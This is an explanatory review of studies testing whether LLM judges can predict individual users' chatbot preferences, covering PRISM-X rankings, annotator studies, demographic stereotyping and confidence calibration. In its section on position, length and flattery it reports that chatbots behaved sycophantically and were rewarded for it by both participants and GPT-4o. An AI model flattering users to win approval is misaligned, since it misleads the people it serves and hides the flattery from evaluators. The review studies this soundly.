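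Hirota and colleagues describe an idea for customizing electronic medical records according to each worker's role. The target expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The judge shown that expert's examples also gave it 2, while the judge shown mixed examples gave it 4. Both judges described the idea similarly, as a plausible extension of the patent, but applied different thresholds for innovativeness.

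Learning how strict a user is would not help a judge with PRISM pairs. A strict user might score two replies 40 and 30 where a generous one scores them 90 and 80, but both prefer the same reply. To predict choices, a judge has to learn what changes the order of the replies. Hirota's team partly checked for this by comparing which ideas the expert and the judge each placed above their own median, which removes differences in strictness. With the Qwen3 judges, the target expert's examples still gave better overlap on five of the six dimensions. On technical validity, the overlap rose from 0.59 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on competitive advantage it rose only from 0.72 to 0.73.

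## Ranking whole conversations for returning PRISM participants

The PRISM results so far come from judges that compared single replies from 2023. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues asked the 530 returning participants to rank whole conversations with four newer models, and had GPT-4o produce a ranking in each participant's place. Ranking whole conversations is closer to how researchers use simulated users, which often talk to a chatbot before scoring it.

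### How the participants ranked the models

All four chatbots had instructions to keep their replies to about 50 words. The generic model had no training on PRISM. The pooled model learned from the combined PRISM choices of many participants, and the personalized model had the same training plus a small set of learned numbers for each user. The prompted model had no PRISM training but received a description of the participant. In some trials the description contained only demographics, and in others it also included the participant's written preferences and a summary of past choices.

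Participants didn't know which model was which. They held conversations in four domains: any subject they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The original PRISM did not include the wellbeing domain. In each domain, participants picked the best of four opening replies, had two minutes to continue with whichever models they chose, and then ranked all four models. They sent each model only about three messages on average.

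Kirk and colleagues summarized the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Each chatbot j gets a strength λ_j, and the strengths add up to 1. The probability that a participant ranks j first is λ_j, and the probability that j ranks above k is λ_j / (λ_j + λ_k).

| Model | Strength (probability of first place) | Ranked above the generic model |
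|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 0.31 | 59% |
| Pooled | 0.30 | 58% |
| Generic | 0.22 | – |
| Prompted | 0.17 | 43% |

Participants clearly preferred the two models trained on PRISM choices, but personalization added very little to pooled training. They ranked the personalized model above the pooled one 51% of the time (95% interval 49% to 53%). When they rated the conversations from 0 to 100, the personalized model scored about 1.5 points higher.

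### Two tasks for GPT-4o

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, description of personal values and 2023 statement of how a chatbot should behave, but none of the participant's earlier choices. They gave it two versions of the task.

In one setup, GPT-4o read the transcripts of the participant's own four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it got the same instruction as the participant, such as to discuss something controversial, and held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them, sending as many messages as the participant had. Kirk and colleagues regard ranking the transcripts as easier because GPT-4o can see what the participant talked about. Holding new conversations is more realistic because a team simulating its users normally has no human transcripts.

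GPT-4o was instructed to rank solely by personal preference, and especially by the written statement. Such statements can be of little help. For example, the appendix includes the profile of a retired man aged 55 to 64 whose entry under preferences is about the value of teamwork and doesn't mention chatbots. It reads like an answer about personal values, so it may come from the wrong survey field. GPT-4o was also instructed to give the ranking before the explanation, so it probably didn't reason in writing before it decided.

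### How often GPT-4o matched the individual

The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants. Each trial is one participant's ranking in one domain, and the comparison excludes trials in which a human conversation had a technical error. It measures how often GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite and the average Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the participant's, which converts to the share of pairs both ordered the same way. The last column shows GPT-4o's gain over chance in picking the favorite, as a share of the gap between chance and participants' self-consistency.

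| Source of the ranking | Favorite correct | Average tau | Pairs ordered alike | Headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, new conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, participant's transcripts | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% | 34% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 79% | 100% |

Both versions did better than chance but agreed with the participants far less than the participants agreed with themselves. The gap between the versions is too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% interval for tau is 0.20 to 0.25 with the transcripts and 0.09 to 0.14 with new conversations.

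The self-consistency figure is a reasonable ceiling for ranking the transcripts, since the participant's ratings and ranking concern the same four conversations. It is too high for the other version, in which GPT-4o and the participant judged the same models but read different texts. A model that gives one person a good answer about divorce may give another a poor one about football. A fairer ceiling would be how often a participant picks the same favorite model after new conversations in the same domain.

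Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model participants wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. The favorites implied by these measures matched participants' stated favorites only about 30% to 39% of the time, also below 68.8%. GPT-4o with the transcripts predicted stated favorites about as well as this behavior did, or slightly better.

The domain made no detectable difference to how accurately GPT-4o ranked the transcripts. With new conversations, average tau was about 0.06 when the subject was free, 0.14 for emotional wellbeing and 0.17 for values. A free subject may give GPT-4o the most room to bring up something the participant never would. But when Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o start from the participant's actual opening message, overall accuracy hardly changed, with tau at about 0.1 and the favorite correct in about 32% of trials. A different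 opening message therefore can't explain much of the shortfall.

Only about 7% of the variation in tau for the transcripts was between participants, and the rest was between trials of the same participant. GPT-4o's failures were therefore not concentrated in a few participants.

### One ranking for everybody

These scores need a baseline that knows nothing about the individual. The published win probabilities make it possible to calculate one. Suppose a rule gives every participant the same prediction: personalized first, then pooled, generic and prompted. For each pair of models, it is right as often as participants put those two models in that order:

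| Predicted order | Participants who agree |
|---|---|
| Personalized above pooled | 51% |
| Personalized above generic | 59% |
| Personalized above prompted | 65% |
| Pooled above generic | 58% |
| Pooled above prompted | 64% |
| Generic above prompted | 57% |
| Average | 59% |

The fixed ranking orders 59% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to a tau of 0.18. It puts the personalized model first, which matches the participant's favorite about 31% of the time. Another statistical model in the study, fitted only to first places, implies about 33%. Kirk and colleagues don't report this baseline. It is calculated here from their fitted figures, so it could differ slightly from a direct count over the 1,855 trials.

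The rule has an advantage over GPT-4o because it uses the identity of the model behind each conversation, which the judge's prompt omitted, and takes the overall order of the models from the participants' own rankings. Taking the order from the same data inflates the rule's average very little, since swapping the two nearly tied models at the top would lower it only from 59.0% to 58.7%.

With the transcripts, GPT-4o ordered 61% of pairs correctly, 2 points more than the fixed ranking. It led by more, about 7 to 9 points, at predicting the favorite. The fixed ranking does best on pairs that include the unpopular prompted model, but it has almost no basis for choosing between the two strongest models, so it predicts favorites poorly. With new conversations, GPT-4o did worse than the fixed ranking on pairs and about the same at predicting the favorite.

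So a method that uses no profile or conversation can achieve most of the pair accuracy in this study. A team that already has rankings from a few hundred people could predict the next person's pairs about as well by repeating the overall order. A team with no human rankings can't use this method, and a simulator may be its only source of an order.

The judge's lead in identifying the participant's favorite doesn't show that the profile helped. Even without a profile, a judge can see from the transcripts that one model gave a vague answer, and most readers would mark it down for that. All three of the study's conditions, including the one with the participant's opening message, gave GPT-4o the right person's profile. The study didn't test a judge without a profile or one with another participant's profile, so the gain from personalization is unknown. Researchers could run both tests without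 asking any participant to come back.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared model judges with real users of a tool that writes personalized research reports. Four judges were given information about each user and six worked examples, and predicted whether the user would like or dislike an output. The test set had two liked outputs for each disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did better than that.

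### Why the averages agree when individuals don't

Model strengths estimated from GPT-4o's rankings correlated with those from human rankings at 0.98 for new conversations, compared with 0.99 for the transcripts. The typical error was about 0.01, while the human strengths ranged from 0.17 to 0.31.

This is compatible with weak individual predictions because a model's strength depends only on how often it takes each place in the rankings, not on who ranked it there. If we shuffled the rankings so that each participant got a stranger's, the strengths would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. But the stranger's favorite would match the participant's only 0.31² + 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.17² = 26% of the time, and the same calculation for the six pairs of models gives 52% ordered the same way. A simulator could therefore reproduce the averages perfectly while predicting individuals hardly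 better than chance.

*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in recommendation, where model-written labels ranked competing systems much as human labels did, despite sizeable errors on individual items. An overall ranking can also describe individual users poorly. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), about 70% of 115 users had rankings of language models that correlated below 0.50 with the overall ranking. Some of that difference must be noise, because each user's ranking is based only on that user's votes.

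A high correlation across only four models is weak evidence, even about the averages. In PRISM-X, the four models fall into a stronger and a weaker pair. A simulator that captured only this split, giving the trained models 0.30 each and the others 0.20 each, would correlate with the human strengths at 0.95. If we treat the four as a sample of the models a team might compare, the standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.99 runs from about 0.60 to nearly 1.

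Reply length matches the human results as well as GPT-4o does. In the participants' conversations, opening replies averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Those averages correlate with the human strengths at 0.99 (again calculated from published figures, treating the two trained models' replies as equally long). Participants may have been persuaded by something other than length, since longer replies usually contain more. But a simulator that only preferred longer conversations would have ranked the three groups in the same order as the participants did.

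A high correlation can conceal a wrong ranking. In the condition that started from the participant's opening message, the strengths correlated at 0.95 with the human ones, yet the prompted model ranked above the generic one, although participants clearly preferred the generic one. With the transcripts, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, again reversing the human order. That reversal is harder to call a mistake, because participants barely separated the two. But a developer of personalized chatbots would want a simulator to show whether personal training beats pooled training, and here it would have suggested the wrong answer.

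Researchers in other fields have described the same problems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) warns that adding systems of very different quality raises the correlation between two rankings, even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart. According to *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), a few unusually good or bad systems can inflate the ordinary correlation coefficient, and repeating the experiment could give a different value. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation of one standard summary metric.

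Nor does a new judge always recover the human order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine chatbots, with no information about the voters. Agreement with single votes was low for all five, with a median kappa of 0.22, but their rankings of the chatbots varied widely:

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking |
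|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A tau of 0.89 means that the judge and the voters ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots alike, and 0.17 means 21 of 36. The two best judges were also more consistent than individual voters. For 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, they needed only 25 verdicts to reliably favor the chatbot that people preferred, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of those pairs. A judge that agrees poorly with each voter can therefore still be efficient for comparing chatbots on average, provided its preferences are close to the average voter's.

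Without human votes, a team couldn't tell whether it had picked a judge that performs like Flash-Lite or one that performs like Luna. The correlation is also little help in identifying the kind of errors a judge makes. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones but with randomly placed errors, and each real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. Researchers therefore couldn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones using the ranking of nine chatbots alone, and PRISM-X had only four chatbots.

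### Position, length and flattery

The order of the conversations in the prompt affected GPT-4o far more than the order on the screen affected participants. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models in every trial, so each position should receive 25% of first places if order had no effect.

| Position | Participants | GPT-4o, transcripts | GPT-4o, new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
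| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

To pick each position equally often, GPT-4o would have had to choose a different favorite in at least 10% of the transcript trials and about 20% of the others. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, which keeps this bias from favoring any one model, so the averages are still usable. But the bias makes individual predictions less accurate, because a favorite chosen for its position matches the participant's only by luck. A tester could reduce this error by running each trial four times, with every conversation once in each position, and averaging the ranks. Kirk and colleagues don't describe doing this, so 40.1% may understate how well GPT-4o can do with the same profiles.

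In ranking the transcripts, GPT-4o also favored sycophantic, specific and longer replies about as much as the participants did. Kirk and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, score the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, including specificity and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). At equal length, the odds that a participant ranked a conversation first rose by 18% for each extra point of sycophancy and by 33% for each extra point of specificity. The odds rose by 15% for every 100 additional characters.

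With new conversations, GPT-4o gave less credit than participants did to chatbots that acted like a friend. The main text reports no other differences in these traits, but the appendix marks two small ones as significant. GPT-4o gave somewhat more weight to sycophancy and slightly less to length than participants did.

Shared tastes like these raise agreement even when the simulator has no information about the individual. They also prevent a developer from using a simulator to detect flattery. The personalized and pooled models were more sycophantic than the others, and both participants and GPT-4o ranked them higher for it.

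### What simulated users talk about

The new conversations had another problem that better judging would not fix. Simulated users leaned toward stock debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only humans brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration, and GPT-4o couldn't bring up events that happened after its training data ended. Simulated users were also much more alike than real users, especially when they talked about emotional wellbeing.

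Simulated users also wrote differently from real users. On the same 1-to-10 scale, they scored higher for sycophancy toward the chatbot (3.4 versus 1.2) and lower for naturalness (2.3 versus 7.3). They often repeated pieces of their profile word for word, which real people rarely do.

In response, the chatbots were more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated with simulated users than with humans, the last by 1.25 points. Human users who flattered the chatbot more tended to get more flattery back, while simulated users who did so got slightly less. GPT-4o was therefore ranking conversations that the participant would have been unlikely to have, with chatbots that behaved differently from the ones the participant met.

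Kirk and colleagues call their simulator widely used but relatively naive, and say their results don't show the limit of what better methods could do. That caveat is fair, because GPT-4o was well behind the frontier by the time of the study and was not given the past choices that helped judges most on the original PRISM pairs. The researchers recommend shuffling the presentation order, starting simulated conversations from current news, and adjusting simulated users until they write more like people.

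## Which users and topics the judge gets wrong

GPT-4o's agreement with PRISM-X participants differed little from person to person, but each participant ranked at most four sets of conversations. He et al. collected 100 judgments per person on each of two tasks and found that some people were much harder to predict than others.

### Predicting from choices and spoken reasons

The 32 annotators were professional data labelers. They compared pairs of replies from a public dataset of chatbot conversations released by Anthropic, choosing the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in the other. They could always answer "neutral" instead. Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. They made 4,200 judgments in total, with three people judging each conversation.

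While the annotators worked, the software logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards they watched a replay of each decision and explained it aloud. Each judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five minutes more.

The judge saw one, two, four or eight demonstrations from a pool of 40 of an annotator's judgments, then predicted that annotator's other 60. For each, it predicted whether the annotator had a preference and, if so, for which reply. The table shows averages across four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) and all four numbers of demonstrations.

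| What the judge saw of the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments, logs and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Including users' spoken reasons improved the judge's accuracy, while including interface logs mostly reduced it. He et al. suggest that this is because a model can use criteria that a person has put into words, but can infer little about intent from a click. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations up to four, then leveled off.

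The recommended setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without demonstrations. He and colleagues tested both gains as if they had planned the comparison in advance, and both were significant. But this setting was the best of 64 on harmlessness, so 9.9 points is probably more than a tester would see with new annotators. Collecting eight explained judgments also takes each person at least 45 minutes.

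The right person's examples gave the judge an advantage of three to four points, on average, over other people's examples. The researchers report that this advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, which would suggest that the judge was learning about the person. It did grow for harmlessness, from zero with one demonstration to about 4 points with eight. On helpfulness, it was already 4 points with one demonstration and stayed there, and a single example can hardly teach a model so much about someone. The researchers let the judge answer only A or B for two helpfulness annotators who almost never answered "neutral", which built those annotators' habits into the procedure. That can't fully explain the helpfulness result, because the advantage appeared for 20 of the 21 annotators.

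### Who is hard to predict

The judge's accuracy for individual annotators, averaged over all 64 settings, ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. Some of this spread is noise, because each person had only 60 test items. The score from one setting has a standard error of about 6 points, and averaging over many settings removes only part of that error because they all use the same items.

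Personalization did not help the people who were easiest to predict. For the annotator at 65.5%, the four models averaged 66.7% with no demonstrations. The largest gain was for a harmlessness annotator whose choices the judges matched an average of 12% of the time without conditioning and 53% with demonstrations.

Going by the published scores for each person, demonstrations raised average accuracy for 10 of the 21 harmlessness annotators and lowered it for 11. Accuracy across all 21 rose by 2.8 points on average, but only because of large gains for three people. For the other 18, it fell by 1.4 points on average. These figures include the settings with interface logs, so a good setting would look better, but they show why a tester should report each user's gain as well as the mean.

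He and colleagues found two characteristics that predicted which users the judges got wrong more often. One was how often a user answered "neutral", which correlated with accuracy at −0.89 on helpfulness but only −0.27 on harmlessness. Much of this is because the judges rarely answered "neutral" without demonstrations, while the annotators did so in 31% of helpfulness judgments and 44% of harmlessness judgments. Items the annotator called neutral therefore account for over three-quarters of the unconditioned judges' errors on harmlessness and about 60% on helpfulness. Even with demonstrations, the judges recognized only 36% and 24% of neutral answers.

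People who often disagreed with the other annotators were also harder to predict. The correlation between disagreement and accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. After allowing for neutral answers, the correlations were −0.58 and −0.43 respectively, though the helpfulness figure narrowly missed significance. The study didn't retest annotators, so its data can't show whether the disagreement came from unusual taste or carelessness.

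For the ten people who did both tasks, the rate of neutral answers correlated at 0.73 between tasks, while accuracy correlated at only 0.18. The researchers conclude that answering "neutral" is a stable habit but being predictable is not. Ten people are too few to establish the second point, since the 95% interval for the accuracy correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.7.

Test pairs from PRISM have no neutral answer. The nearest equivalent is two replies with almost the same score, and requiring a minimum score gap removes those pairs. A PRISM test may therefore leave out many of the pairs that make a user hard to predict. Reporting the share of each user's pairs removed this way would show whether it does.

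### Unusual choices and a simple habit

The annotator disagreed with the other two, who agreed with each other, on 20% of harmlessness judgments and 23% of helpfulness judgments. The majority baseline gets all of these items wrong, while the personalized judge gave the annotator's exact answer on about 36% of them. But averaged over all settings, the judge did not significantly beat the per-person majority baseline.

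Both can be true because the per-person baseline also gets some deviation items right. Take an invented annotator who answers "neutral" on half of 100 items, often when the other two prefer one of the replies:

| Prediction | Correct on 20 deviation items | Correct on 80 other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Always "neutral" | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Personalized judge | 7 | 42 | 49 |

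The judge recovers 35% of the unusual answers, but it makes so many mistakes on ordinary items that a constant answer does as well. (The break-even formula given earlier shows how accurate it would have to be there to beat the majority.)

Where possible, He and colleagues also gave the judge equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples, whatever the annotator's real mix. The judge therefore couldn't learn from the examples how often that person answers "neutral", which is the information the constant answer relies on. Stating that rate in the prompt would be an easy improvement to test. The average over 64 settings also includes many poor ones. The recommended setting scored 8 to 9 points above the per-person baseline, although the paper doesn't test that difference.

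The 36% figure is weaker evidence of personal knowledge than it seems, because random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time. He et al. also found that the judge departed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often on deviation items than on others. But people disagreed on those items, so the replies were probably closer in quality, which would make any judge more likely to depart from the majority. Testing the unconditioned judge and the control judge, which was given other people's examples, on the same deviation items would show how much of the 36% depends on knowledge of the individual user. The control's overall result is better evidence that the judge learned something about individuals.

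### Groups that gain and groups that lose

Telling a judge the user's demographic group can help with some groups and hurt with others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* used ratings from 971 annotators, who scored texts on five-point scales. For each text, it compared the distribution of a group's ratings with the probabilities each model gave to the five answers. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they lie at opposite ends of the scale.

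Without a profile, the models trained to follow instructions matched White annotators better than Black annotators. Naming the group slightly improved the match for White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, though the gain for college graduates disappeared under a different measure. Naming the group worsened the match for women, Asian people, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black people, whose score fell by 0.033.

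The score fell most for ratings of offensive comments, by 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one scale point further from the group's real ratings. The score did not fall for any minority group on politeness ratings.

The study attributes the losses to stereotypes. Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but naming the group raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. An interview format, which Lutz and colleagues found can reduce stereotyping, made the results worse here. Versions of the same models without instruction training improved for every group, which suggests that instruction training is a cause.

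These results describe distributions of ratings within groups, not individual choices. Suppose 60% of a group prefers reply A. A judge that picks A at random 60% of the time matches the group's distribution exactly, but it predicts a given member's preference correctly only 52% of the time. A judge that always picks A matches the distribution poorly but is right 60% of the time. The losses above therefore don't show that a judge would pick the wrong reply more often for Black users.

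Users' own choices could show which users the judge gets wrong, but there is little direct evidence. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained small models on PRISM choices and measured how much more probable each model made the preferred reply than the rejected one. The difference tended to be smaller for education groups with few participants. But the models received no user profiles, and the test used only 425 examples, so the smallest groups must have contributed very few.

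PRISM has enough people for a rough comparison of its larger groups, such as its 969 White and 122 Black participants (Kirk et al.). With 20 pairs per person and the assumptions from the earlier sample-size table, a test could detect a difference of about 4 points in personalization gain between these two groups. For the 21 non-binary participants, a test could detect a gain only if it exceeded 8 points.

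### Everyday, value-laden and controversial prompts

No published study appears to report a persona-conditioned judge's accuracy separately for each of PRISM's three types of conversation. In PRISM-X, the type of conversation made no detectable difference when GPT-4o ranked participants' own transcripts. Survey research gives some idea of where a profile might help.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 detailed personas and compared its predictions with people's real answers. After subtracting each question's average from both, it found that the predictions explained 4.4% of the remaining differences between people. The part of the predictions specific to a given person and question explained 13.4% of the differences on questions about policy support, but only 0.4% on other questions. People's answers contained about as much of this kind of information in both sets, so the model missed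 it on the other questions.

This suggests that a profile will help the judge more with political prompts than with everyday ones. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also suggests this, because it found that models matched people's judgments of social norms better than their personal choices. But a PRISM user who asks about immigration may prefer one reply for its tone or detail, and knowing the user's politics won't help much in predicting that preference.

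PRISM's data would allow a direct test. Most participants had conversations of all three kinds, so a tester can compare the same people across them:

1. Draw one pair of opening replies from each conversation.
2. Run the judge with and without the profile.
3. Compute the personalization gain for each kind of conversation.

If the three kinds are equally common, each has about 2,670 conversations. If exactly one judge is right on 20% of pairs, the test could detect a difference of about 3.5 points between two kinds.

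The tester should also compare pairs with similar score gaps and report refusals separately. Otherwise a difference between topics might only mean that chatbots refuse controversial requests more often. The kind of conversation is an imperfect guide to topic, because people who could discuss anything sometimes chose politics or religion. Kirk and colleagues describe the whole PRISM dataset as skewed toward subjective and controversial topics. To study everyday prompts, a researcher would have to label the topics and check a sample by hand.

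*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) models PRISM ratings using the type of conversation, the rater's demographics and the values common in the rater's country of birth, while allowing for differences between raters and between chatbots. A similar model could use the pair score D from the earlier sample-size calculation in place of the ratings.

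### Countries and languages

Papers on PRISM don't seem to report accuracy by country either. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated survey respondents from 30 European countries with two small open-weight models. Adding the country's name to a respondent's age, birth year and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but within countries the predictions had almost no relation to individuals' answers. The models did not predict individuals better in the countries whose averages they predicted well.

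*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with a simple lookup that predicts a person's answer from demographics. On a US survey, no model beat the lookup. On an international survey of values, all four were 14 to 22 points less accurate than the lookup when the prompt asked for a single answer.

The effect of a profile also varies by country. In *Whose Norms?*, personas brought models slightly closer to response rates in India and the United States, made almost no difference in Brazil, and tended to move models further from response rates in the United Kingdom and South Africa. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had model judges score AI-generated stories for five African communities. Judges scored stories for the Xichangana community 35 to 45 points higher than its representatives did, and no judge's scores reliably tracked those of the AmaXhosa representatives. Both studies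 measure agreement with group results, but a judge that scores 40 points too high might still rank two replies correctly for a particular user.

Most countries in PRISM have too few participants to report separately, so a tester could use a mixed-effects model, which pulls the estimates for small samples toward the overall average. This won't reveal a small effect in a country with 27 participants, but it will keep a few unusual people from making one country look exceptional.

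Community Alignment is better suited than PRISM to testing whether the judge's accuracy varies by language, because PRISM's participants are English speakers. Zhang and colleagues report that 66% of Community Alignment's comparisons are not in English, and that the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Language and country largely coincide, so to separate their effects, a tester could run the judge on each pair of responses in the original language and in English translation, using the same user's choice as the label both times.

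*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents' answers in Lithuanian and English. The answers differed by 0.26 points per question on average, with a correlation of 0.89. The study had human answers only in Lithuanian, so these figures measure the model's consistency across languages rather than its agreement with real respondents. Refusals can also distort such comparisons. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), Gemini gave usable answers to 79% of value questions when asked to predict a third person's response, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4, because it often refused in certain languages. A tester who drops refusals would therefore compare languages on different sets of questions.

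### Three sources of error

A judge may predict wrongly because it lacks information, because it follows its own taste or because the user is inconsistent. A single error rarely reveals its cause, but each cause leaves a different pattern across many errors:

| Source of error | What the data would show | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Relevant facts about the user correct the errors, and people reading the same profile make similar ones | Add explained choices, or show the profile to human readers |
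| The judge's taste | Errors favor the same kind of reply for very different users, and other judges make different errors | Run several judges and compare what each one favors |
| The user's inconsistency | The user often reverses the choice, and neither more information nor a better judge helps much | Repeat pairs after a delay |

In He's study, adding spoken reasons to the judgments raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, so the judgments alone had left out useful information. When Dong and colleagues gave people the same profiles as GPT-4, the people did about as well as the model, which suggests that the profiles also lacked information. A model may fill such gaps with whatever is typical of the user's group. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models inferred preferences from past conversations less accurately when those preferences went against a stereotype.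 Errors concentrated among people who are unusual for their group would suggest that a model is filling gaps this way.

The judges' reluctance to answer "neutral" is an error of taste or habit, because it affected almost every annotator in the same way. A judge's taste is harder to detect on ordinary pairs. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare replies on attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. The judges often agreed on which reply was clearer or more detailed but disagreed on which was better, because they gave the attributes different weight. A tester can estimate these weights from a judge's verdicts with and without a user's profile. If the user's past choices favor short replies but adding the profile hardly changes the judge's preference for detail, the judge is still following its own taste.

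A profile may weaken this tendency without removing it. In *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), AI agents repeatedly chose between two pages that a user had already shown they liked. Their picks were more mainstream than a random selection from the same pages. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations for agents with information about the user, compared with 0.21 for agents without it.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a standard greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The paper classifies 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.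 This classification is based partly on the content of the prompt, so it can't show independently that people lack preferences about everyday replies.

It is unclear how common such reversals are. Of 683 pairs of identical or very similar items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But the reported average difference across all 683 is 23.7 points. For both figures to be right, those 136 pairs would have to differ by more than 58 points on average, whereas the 44 identical cases averaged 35. A change in score also does not necessarily mean a change in choice. PRISM participants scored replies side by side, so the same greeting could score lower next to a better one even if the participant's preference between it and any other reply stayed the same.

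*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reduced the effect of users' inconsistency by testing its models only on choices that users had called "much better", which they repeated more consistently. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the pairs that a judge is most likely to get wrong. If users see the same pairs twice, a tester can keep the harder pairs and check whether users reverse their choices more often where the judge was wrong. For example, if users reverse 20% of the choices that the judge predicted correctly and 45% of those it got wrong, many of its errors are on pairs where the user had no firm preference.

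## Confidence filters and correction with human labels

A judge that is right about 70% of the time may still be useful if a tester can tell which predictions to trust or how far the averages are off. A confidence filter drops the predictions the judge is unsure of. Statistical correction keeps every prediction and uses a small sample of users' own labels to adjust the average.

### A certainty score from the judge

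Dong and colleagues asked each judge for a choice and a certainty score from 1 to 100, a method called verbalized confidence. In their prompt, a score of 20 or less meant that the profile offered little evidence for the choice, and a score above 80 meant that it offered "direct and explicit evidence". They set the threshold for a confident prediction at 80. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of pairs that remain, and increases accuracy if the scores are informative.

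| Judge on PRISM | Coverage | Confident predictions correct | Other predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 612 of 871 (70.3%) |
| Command R+ | 15% | 133 of 149 (89.3%) | 587 of 852 (68.9%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 570 of 758 (75.2%) | 150 of 240 (62.5%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 520 of 773 (67.3%) | 135 of 227 (59.5%) |

The filter raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 90%, but it discarded 612 of the 720 correct predictions. The 90% is also uncertain, since it comes from 120 pairs and has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94% even if the pairs are independent.

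The two weaker models gave high confidence scores to most pairs, so the same threshold removed few of their errors. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was confident about 97% of its predictions and right about 57% of those, which was no better than its accuracy on the rest. Command R+ reached the threshold on only 2 of 3,015 OpinionQA items. A threshold that works for one model and dataset can therefore be useless for another.

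Dong and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 outperforms human guessers when it is confident. On the 300 OpinionQA items that crowd workers judged, GPT-4 was right on 38 of its 48 confident predictions (79%), and the workers' majority vote was right on 30 of its 42 confident predictions (71%). The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, and the two sets of items may differ.

### Calibration and the choice of threshold

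A judge is calibrated if its stated certainty matches its accuracy, so that 80% of its predictions with a score of 80 are right. GPT-4's PRISM predictions were right more often than its scores, read literally, would suggest, about 64% of the time at scores near 50 and 90% near 80. This makes sense because the prompt asked about evidence in the profile, but the judge could also compare the replies.

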